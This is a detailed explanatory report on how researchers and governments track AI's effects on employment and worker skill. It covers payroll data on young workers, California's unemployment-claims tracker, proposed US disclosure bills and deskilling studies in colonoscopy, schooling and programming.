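The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, where AI can do little. This helps explain the interest-rate result, which may seem surprising because the Federal Reserve began raising rates eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers warn, however, that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may capture office work poorly.

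Controlling for education halves the gap, from 17.9 points to 9.1. The larger figure is the better estimate if graduates' jobs are shrinking because AI is good at what colleges teach, since the control then removes part of AI's real effect. If graduates are struggling for a separate reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is better. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce with more than 35% college graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range. With all three controls, the margin of error runs from a gap of about 19 points to a small advantage for the exposed jobs.

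In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young people still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, which is evidence against the idea that education alone explains the pattern.

The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Exposed occupations did unusually well then because office staff could work from home. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in them rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points, the first 13 of which reversed that rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that relative employment was back at its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years, which a return to normal would not explain. However, their baseline covers only two years, so it gives little indication of how far relative employment might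 drift by itself.

The dashboard's notes describe an earlier analysis in which the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 under the broadest set of controls. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that other factors probably caused the earlier declines. ADP dates the start of the contraction to October 2023, so anyone who had treated those first months as a warning about AI would probably have been responding to a false alarm, even if the later decline was real.

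### Rival explanations

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes young people's difficulties to a "low-hire, low-fire" job market, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. This hurts newcomers most because they don't already have jobs. Fortune (2026) reported his argument alongside Brynjolfsson's comment that, whatever the cause, "it's not going away". A general hiring slowdown explains why young workers do worse than older ones, but it explains less well why young stock clerks and home health aides have not shared young programmers' losses.

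Other economists have looked for the same pattern in different data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises four of these studies, and their results differ.

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) compared firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply in the adopting firms, mostly in exposed occupations, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms also removed tasks that AI could do from their junior job advertisements. If this is right, the dashboard is tracking an effect of AI, and data on which firms adopt it would give a more precise warning than occupational exposure scores. But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that had already decided to employ fewer juniors might adopt AI for that reason, and the comparison would then overstate AI's effect.

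Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. AI may not be the cause. In that case, the series would still be a sound warning that young people in these occupations are in trouble, but discouraging AI at work would not address the reason. Or encouragement may be a poor measure of exposure, because employees use chatbots without being asked and a firm may stop hiring because of what it expects AI to do next year.

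ADP removes firms' names from its data, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot repeat either test and compared states instead. In the states that use Claude most relative to the size of their workforce, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth fell by about 19%. The decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology companies, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

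Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the junior share of hiring fell in occupations exposed to AI, but that remote work could explain the fall. Trainees at home have less chance to learn from colleagues, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. In that case, the occupational exposure score would mainly reflect whether a job is done at a computer, and the remedy would be better training or more time in the office.

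Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same statistical model to the ADP data and found the opposite. With both factors in the model, the relationship with AI became stronger and the one with remote work largely disappeared. Their team used payrolls and defined junior workers by age, while the other team used online profiles and job advertisements and defined them by role. The payroll data also show the gap in jobs that nobody can do from home, including AI-exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, the question isn't settled, because two careful teams ran the same model and disagreed about which factor matters.

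The fourth study, by Tucker (2026) at the US Census Bureau, used government records by state and industry. Early-career hiring in exposed industries fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, but in the adjusted figures some of the trends may have begun earlier. If they did, part of the gap continues an older decline, and measuring from November 2022 wrongly attributes that part to AI. The study also supports the dashboard, because its unadjusted figures show a similar pattern by age and exposure in records that do not come from ADP's customers.

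### Whether the sample represents the country

ADP's customers are larger than the average US firm, and a firm must survive for five years to stay in the sample. If young programmers were moving from such firms to start-ups, the dashboard would record the jobs they left but not the ones they took.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their figures against the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 in the survey, where the margin of error included zero. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources showed similar gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the ADP data showed a gap of 7.4 points but exposed jobs did 24.5 points better in the survey.

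Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, which changed the weights it gives respondents. Without the weights, the national gap rises to 4.7 points, still far below the gap in ADP's data. The evidence for a decline is therefore good for young people in white-collar industries at established firms. There is probably a decline in the country as a whole too, but its size is unknown.

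The choice of headline figure has also changed. In the November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16% relative decline after controlling for events that affected whole firms. They then improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing codes, and the controlled estimates proved fragile. Under the original settings, the estimate for the most exposed fifth is now about 5%, less than half the August 2025 figure, and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the next fifth held up. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary for general readers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI has caused.

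The Stanford researchers now lead with the 19% shortfall because it requires no modelling. Anyone can see how it is calculated, which makes it a better figure to publish every month. But because it comes first, most people will quote it, even though it doesn't control for any other factors.

### Call centres as a single sentinel occupation

The dashboard also reports a few occupations separately, because an average over hundreds can hide changes in any one of them. Employment of customer service representatives, who are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, has fallen noticeably at ages 22 to 30 and grown at older ages, much as it has for software developers. Among stock clerks, in the second least exposed fifth, employment has little relationship to age. Among home health aides, whose work is physical and personal, the youngest group has grown fastest. These last two occupations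 provide a rough check, because a decline in every occupation would suggest that the cause was the economy rather than AI.

Call centres look like a good place to watch for AI's effects on employment, because much of the work is scripted conversation and companies in many countries do it in much the same way. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. The firm also tracked what happened to workers who left, which few indicators do. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of them found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

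Figures from the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, seem to contradict it. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that the country's contact centres and business-process firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association. Both reports can be true. The association also counts firms that do bookkeeping and other office work for foreign clients, and its figure covers a single calendar year. Companies in rich countries may also be sending more of their remaining calls to the Philippines, in which case employment there could grow while the world total shrank. Relying only on domestic figures could then lead Americans to mistake offshoring for automation, and Filipino officials to miss the decline until it reached their country.

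The association has an interest in reporting growth. Revelio's data in the Lambert and Schindler study came from online professional profiles and job advertisements, and if its call-centre estimates rely on similar sources, they will miss workers who never put their jobs online. A warning from one occupation therefore needs a second source and a check on whether the work has moved elsewhere.

### The Transformation Tracker

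The Stanford lab also watches the whole economy. Its Transformation Tracker, which it launched as the Takeoff Tracker, looks for signs of explosive growth, in which machines replace human labour so thoroughly that investment in more machines is enough to keep output accelerating. The idea comes from a 2021 paper by the economist William Nordhaus, who proposed six tests and concluded that such a change was not near. The lab kept three of his tests and added others, for a total of 12 indicators. These were their grades in May 2026:

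| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| None (7) | Growth in output, in output per hour worked, in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) and in energy use; real interest rates; two measures of capital's share of value along supply chains |
| Mild (3) | Growth in electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets |
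| Strong (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of all business assets |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains the public rules for these grades. In simplified form, they work as follows.

1. The researchers fit a straight-line trend to each indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how widely and for how long it tends to stray from that line.
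2. They simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator has only fluctuated around its 2010 level since.
3. They compare the latest one-year average with the simulated values. An indicator at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is "contradictory". Anything else is neutral.

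The second step has a large effect on the capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software rather than to workers. In its note, the lab writes that the share "continues its historical upward trend" and doesn't mention any acceleration. A steady rise like this can still receive the highest grade. In an invented example, the capital share was 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.3 points every year since 1997, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points around the trend. In 2026 it is 44.8%, exactly on the old trend.

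| Assumption about the trend | Expected share in 2026 | 95th percentile | Grade for 44.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stopped in 2010 (the lab's rule) | 40.0% | 42.5% | Strong |
| It continued | 44.8% | 47.3% | Neutral |

Under the lab's rule, this imaginary indicator would have passed the threshold by 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

The lab deliberately chose a rule that counts a persistent trend as evidence and requires an indicator that had been falling to recover before it can get a good grade. There is a case for this, since a transformation might begin with a gradual shift of income from workers to capital, which a test for sudden breaks alone would miss. But a reader who sees "strong evidence" will probably assume that something has changed recently, when for the capital share the grade means only that the figure is well above its 2010 level.

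A trend fitted from 1997 is also too short to show whether the recent rise in capital's share is unusual compared with the century in which, according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share was stable.

Some indicators would also count as evidence by chance. If all 12 had only fluctuated around their 2010 levels, each would have had a one-in-five chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so on average 2.4 of them would have counted as mild or strong evidence. Five did, but several of the indicators overlap, and two of the five measure the growing weight of software, so the five are not independent. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

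Strong grades across the tracker would not by themselves indicate harm, because output could rise sharply whether most people gained or lost. The capital share comes closest to separating the two cases, because it shows how much of the gain goes to people who live by their work. Interpreting it would still require figures on who owns the capital, since a rising share means something different in a country where pension funds own most of the capital than in one where a few families do.

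## Government trackers of AI and jobs: California and the plans elsewhere

Governments already collect claims for unemployment insurance, which show who has just lost a job. In June 2026 the California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, launched the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, which it built with the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) from these claims. No other US state had tracked claims in this way. The state wants to use the tracker to see where people most need guidance and other help, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026).

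### How the tracker scores a claim

People who apply for benefits choose their last occupation from a list. The tracker then assigns the claim two occupational exposure scores. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores.

- **The potential score** estimates what AI could do. Each task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, as 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and otherwise as 0. The occupation's score is the average, weighted by how important each task is.
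- **The observed score** reflects what people do with Claude. It is the share of Claude conversations that involve the occupation's tasks. If two occupations have a task in common, each gets half of that task's share.

The two scores can rank the same jobs in opposite orders. In an invented example from Hyman and colleagues, 60% of Claude use goes to recording sales, 30% to executing sales and 10% to logging phone calls. Online merchants do the first two tasks, and casino cashiers do all three.

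| | Online merchants | Casino cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Potential score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Observed score | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The cashiers have a lower potential score because they exchange chips for cash by hand, but a higher observed score because they do one more task that people use Claude for. Across real occupations, the correlation between the two scores is 0.55. Mathematicians have the maximum potential score, but their tasks account for only 0.36% of Claude use, compared with 6.16% for computer programmers. The observed score also depends on who Anthropic's customers are. If programmers doubled their use of Claude and translators did not change theirs, the translators' score would fall.

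The tracker labels a claim "high exposure" if the occupation's score is in the top quarter. The labels are rough because the state's list of occupations is coarse. One category covers 15 modern occupations, including bookkeepers (potential score 0.80) and stock clerks (0.18). The category's employment-weighted average is 0.53, above the cut-off of 0.49, so a stock clerk who chooses this category counts as highly exposed.

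### Why the September figures seemed to disagree

Each month the California Policy Lab reports how the three-month average of high-exposure claims has changed since the previous update. The table gives the figures from its *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

| Month | Potential score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | +1.0% | +3.1% |
| August 2026 | −1.2% | −1.0% |
| September 2026 | −4.4% | −9.1% |
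| October 2026 | −1.3% | −2.0% |

In September the average fell from about 52,200 claims to 49,900 on the potential score, and from 71,800 to 65,300 on the observed score. Yet the same update reported that high-exposure claims had risen modestly since August. A journalist could accurately have reported a rise, a 4% fall or a 9% fall.

The average and the monthly figure compare different months. July and August are in both the August average and the September average, so only the months at either end matter:

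change in average = (September claims − June claims) ÷ 3

A fall of 2,300 in the average thus means that September had about 6,900 fewer claims than June. The monthly comparison was also seasonally adjusted to remove changes that recur at the same time every year. The September averages were not adjusted, so they still included any normal difference between June and September.

The observed score may have fallen further because it rates different jobs as highly exposed. Education ranks second among industries for its share of high-exposure claims on the observed score, but tenth on the potential score. School employment follows the academic year, which could make the unadjusted figures swing more.

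The October averages are seasonally adjusted, and the two scores gave similar results. The lab judged every monthly change since July to be within the range of recent fluctuations. Anyone basing a policy on this series would have to choose the score, averaging period and seasonal adjustment in advance.

### What the first report found

Up to May 2026, Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in high-exposure claims. On the potential score, these made up 30.3% of all claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19, and the researchers found no statistically significant increase in the share. But claims did rise in three groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and mostly stayed higher:

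- **College graduates.** High-exposure claims from people with a bachelor's degree rose from about 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still at about 16,000.
- **The San Francisco Bay Area.** High-exposure claims rose by more than half and remained elevated compared with the rest of the state.
- **Technology sectors.** Claims rose sharply in 2023 in the information industry and in professional services, which includes many software developers. Claims in the information industry have since returned to their earlier level, according to the California Center for Population Research's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss*.

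The timing suggests that AI alone did not cause the rise in graduates' claims, which peaked only eight months after ChatGPT appeared, before many firms had time to reorganise around it. Hyman and colleagues think the initial rise probably reflects the job market after the pandemic, when technology firms stopped the rapid hiring of the remote-work boom. They think this explains less well why claims were still high in 2026.

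The Bay Area provides the best evidence. Claims from workers in high-exposure jobs followed similar trends there and in the rest of California before ChatGPT, then diverged. Among graduates, by contrast, the trends for high- and low-exposure jobs already differed before ChatGPT. However, a slump in the technology industry would also hit the Bay Area hardest, so it could explain the divergence there.

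The researchers also tested the tracker on six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from these employers' staff had been about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the layoffs, especially among workers in high-exposure occupations. About 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a large layoff, but this test does not show that it can identify the cause. The researchers relied on company statements and press coverage to link the layoffs to AI, and a software company that dismissed its programmers for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

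### Local harm and chance findings

A statewide total can stay flat while one region does badly. Suppose California has 52,000 high-exposure claims a month, of which 5,000 come from the Bay Area. Claims then rise by 50% in the Bay Area and fall by 5% elsewhere:

5,000 × 1.5 + 47,000 × 0.95 = 7,500 + 44,650 = 52,150

The state's total rises by only 0.3%, which nobody would notice.

Dividing the figures into smaller groups reveals such cases, but it also produces chance findings. The tracker covers 14 regions and 20 industries, and its charts show another 15 groups by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and education. That makes 49 groups. If nothing had really changed, and each group independently had a 5% chance of showing a false rise, the chance of at least one would be:

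1 − 0.95⁴⁹ ≈ 92%

Chance would produce two or three false rises on average, and using both scores would add more opportunities for error. The real groups overlap, so these figures are only a guide. Researchers can guard against false rises by naming the groups they care about in advance, or by requiring stronger evidence for each group. With 49 groups, a common correction would require a result that chance would produce only about once in 1,000 tries, rather than once in 20.

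Hyman and colleagues had good reason to look at the Bay Area and the technology sectors, where firms adopted AI early. But they also chose the "most striking results" for the main report. They could not calculate ordinary margins of error for the group comparisons because they had only one figure per group per month. The three rises are also not independent evidence, since a software engineer with a degree who loses a job in San Francisco counts in all of them.

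Chance alone is still unlikely to explain rises that lasted more than three years. The cause is much less certain, and EDD's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) describes the tracker as a "descriptive signal, not causal evidence". The tracker is good enough for deciding where to send job advisers, because people who have lost work need help whatever the reason, but it would be a poor basis for a tax on companies that use AI.

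### People who never file a claim

The tracker misses graduates who have never been hired, because they cannot be laid off. Many other young workers haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers. This is consistent with the payroll data, in which young people's employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

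Claims also leave out the self-employed, people whose legal status makes them ineligible, and people who find another job quickly, stop looking for work or do not know about the benefits. In addition, the tracker counts people when they first claim, so it cannot show how long they remain out of work. In a steady state:

number unemployed = people losing jobs each month × average months without work

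If 1,000 people lose their jobs every month and take three months to find another, 3,000 are unemployed at any time. If the search takes four months, 4,000 are unemployed, but the number of new unemployment claims does not change.

Something like this seems to have happened nationally. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs any faster. The Richmond Fed's *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) also reports larger falls in job-finding rates in highly exposed occupations. Economists at the Dallas Fed traced young people's lower employment in exposed jobs mainly to fewer of them moving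 straight into work from outside the workforce.

Some people may also be moving into self-employment, which doesn't show up in claims or payrolls. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) reported that the number of self-employed people without staff rose by 20% between 2022–23 and 2025 in the ten most exposed occupations but hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some of the newly self-employed may have found a better way to work, and others may have given up on finding a job.

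Household surveys can reach people who never file for unemployment benefits. Fairlie and Wu counted recent graduates as unemployed if they said they wanted a job, even if the official definition excluded them. This added nearly two percentage points to the group's unemployment rate, but the broader rate did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 either.

### Yale's results for the whole country

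The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, has looked for signs that AI is affecting national employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk should shrink. The researchers found that share broadly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A further analysis on October 14, 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

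These results are strong evidence against mass displacement so far, but they cannot rule out a loss concentrated in a small group. For example, the 19% shortfall among young workers in Stanford's payroll data equals only about 0.8% of the jobs in that sample. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the government's monthly household survey is also too small to analyze narrow age groups in detail by occupational exposure score.

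Kaymak's finding that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations is harder to reconcile with Yale's. Hyman and colleagues cite an earlier Yale study that found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed people's occupations. The two analyses cover different periods, and a hiring slowdown takes time to affect unemployment.

### Asking employers whether AI was the cause

The trackers described so far infer AI's role from a worker's occupation. Two bills in the US Senate would ask employers directly.

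Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require listed companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The department could later extend the requirement to some private companies. Employers would have to count the layoffs and hires "substantially due to" AI, according to PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), and the department would publish the results.

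An honest employer may not know how many layoffs AI caused. Suppose a company loses a large client and buys a chatbot in the same month, then dismisses 100 support staff. Without the chatbot, it would have dismissed 60. The chatbot led to 40 additional dismissals, but managers could defend reporting zero, 40 or 100. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which assesses six bills, also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

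Employers also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs. Blaming AI can make job cuts caused by weak sales or earlier overhiring look like progress, and companies that sell AI can use the claim to advertise their products. But admitting that AI replaced people can anger staff and customers, attract regulators and, if lawmakers ever tax such layoffs, cost money. There is little direct evidence on which motive is stronger. MIT FutureTech's *Here's a glimmer of hope about AI and jobs* (2025) noted that companies were publicly blaming AI before anyone could tell how much of the job loss it had caused.

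The balance probably depends on the audience. A chief executive might credit AI when speaking to investors but leave it off a government form. If the Clarity Act passed, researchers could compare the two statements and at least learn how far to trust employers' answers.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, from Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper, relies less on employers' judgment. It too would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). But it would add questions about AI to federal surveys of households and businesses, set up a research hub in the Labor Department, and encourage companies to share data voluntarily.

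Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods or services" and began asking about "any business function". Reported use rose from 10% to 17%, as Palagashvili told the subcommittee, though firms' actual use had not suddenly changed. Palagashvili supports the bill but wants the government to link firms' answers to its records of hiring and pay. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, without having to ask anyone why a layoff happened.

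Neither bill had left committee as of the latest reports, from June 2026 for the Clarity Act and August for the PREPARE Act. Ascott, writing for the workplace news site Allwork.Space, described the PREPARE Act as "still only a proposal". A third bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would make disclosure voluntary. Its sponsors introduced it on April 30, 2026, and it went to the same committee, according to Congress Docket's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).

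### Plans in Britain and the European Union

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced an official body for this work on June 8, under the Treasury and the science department, with the economist Simon Johnson as chair. The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), says that current estimates rely largely on occupational exposure and that a fuller picture requires evidence of how firms actually use AI. The institute plans to collect regular indicators and provide dashboards for government departments, with separate figures for regions, sectors and groups of people.

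More than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI at work. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to share insights about adoption. Because sharing is voluntary, companies that are proud of how they treat their staff may be more likely to take part than those that have quietly stopped hiring. Tax and other official records would cover both kinds of company, and the institute is exploring access to them.

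The institute does not set policy. A government unit it absorbed had the job of giving timely advice on when new policies should begin, according to IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026). The institute's prospectus names no level of job loss at which it would give such advice.

The European Union is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 two research organisations, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute, brought economists, officials and campaigners to Brussels to rank possible indicators. Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026), in *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, report that the participants gave four of them the highest priority:

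- **Vacancies for junior staff.** This is the best candidate for a sentinel indicator, because it could reveal the missing hires that unemployment claims cannot. But vacancies also fall in any economic downturn.
- **Occupational exposure to AI and adoption by occupation.** These show where to look for harm, and can rise without any.
- **Changes in firms' structure due to AI.** A company might, for example, employ fewer juniors per manager. Measuring this requires someone to decide what AI caused, which is the same problem that the Clarity Act faces.
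- **Labour's share of national output.** This is the other side of the capital share that Stanford's Transformation Tracker follows. It moves slowly and for many reasons.

The participants also worried that evidence on adoption comes from self-reports by people and firms. AI companies hold better data, but they benefit if everyone believes that AI at work is inevitable. Goodger and Wierzbicka therefore want researchers to have a legal right to obtain usage data, whereas Britain relies on agreements. They also want the European Commission's employment department to run live dashboards.

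The workshop's ranking has no official force. But the Commission has committed to setting up an expert group on AI and the labour market, whose tasks will include finding better tools for monitoring and early warning.

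## Measuring skill when the AI is switched off

People can keep their jobs while losing the ability to do them without AI, and neither employment figures nor ordinary performance records would reveal the loss. Suppose a trainee scores 60 out of 100 alone and 80 with AI. A year later, the AI is better and the trainee is worse, so the trainee scores 50 alone and 90 with AI. An employer who sees only the finished work would record an improvement of ten points.

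Measuring deskilling requires testing people without AI at least twice. Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing data rarely include such testing on a large scale. Chat logs cover millions of conversations but contain no tests of what users can do alone. Experiments include tests of this kind but seldom have more than about a thousand participants.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

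During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's performance is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared unaided examinations from about three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. The 19 doctors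 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

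The last column matters for how hospitals judge AI. The software seems to add 2.9 points to detection when compared with unaided examinations in the same months. But detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors achieved before the software arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way, if their doctors had already become worse at working without it.

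The fall has several other possible explanations, including a change in the patients. More were men in the second period, which should have raised the rate, because men have more adenomas. The patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. But doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so age alone could explain a six-point fall only if the older group's share of patients had dropped by about 29 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. The patients may also have differed in less visible ways, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them.

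Workload is harder to dismiss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

Part of the fall may also be due to regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, at 12.1 points. The study had no comparison group of Polish centres that worked without AI over the same winter, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

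Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have paid less attention on days without the software rather than lost a skill, and inattention could be easier to reverse. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per examination did not change, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

### A Norwegian trial with a different result

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

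| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it arrived. The margins of error allow for a fall in the odds of at most 21% for the inexperienced doctors and 24% for the experienced ones, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% is unlikely here. However, the 5 mm limit would hide a loss that affected only smaller growths. The inexperienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have masked some deskilling.

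The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result better indicates how doctors would perform on the day the software fails, and the Norwegian result better indicates how they would perform after months without it.

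A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a "reassuring signal". But doctors normally improve over three years, so this result too could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. This evidence justifies regular measurement but is not enough to estimate how much skill doctors are losing.

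### Experiments on students and programmers

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, because chance decides who gets the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a version of the chatbot whose instructions included teachers' solutions and told it to give hints instead of answers.

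The table shows the share of marks, with the two AI rows calculated from the study's adjusted estimates.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| Standard chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 65% | 32% |

The standard chatbot raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. The hints prevented nearly all of the loss, but students who received them did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

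The chatbot's wrong answers do not seem to explain the loss. When the researchers gave it the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Its errors in reasoning lowered practice marks but had no detectable effect on marks on the matching exam questions. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying answers, so a more accurate chatbot would probably not have prevented the loss. Students who used the standard chatbot also did not think they had learned less. A survey asking people whether AI had weakened their skills could therefore miss the damage.

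In an Anthropic experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 working programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the 17 in the summary. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

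Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
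| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last three groups did about as well as programmers without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The last group's work looked almost the same as the first group's until the follow-up questions. Someone counting requests for finished code in chat logs would have trouble telling the two groups apart, which is another reason to test people directly.

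Other experiments have had mixed results. In one that Fan reviews, 120 students took a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others. In another, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among participants who had asked for explanations.

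### How AI can reverse a test result

A test of unaided skill works only if participants don't use AI. In their first pilot study, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings.

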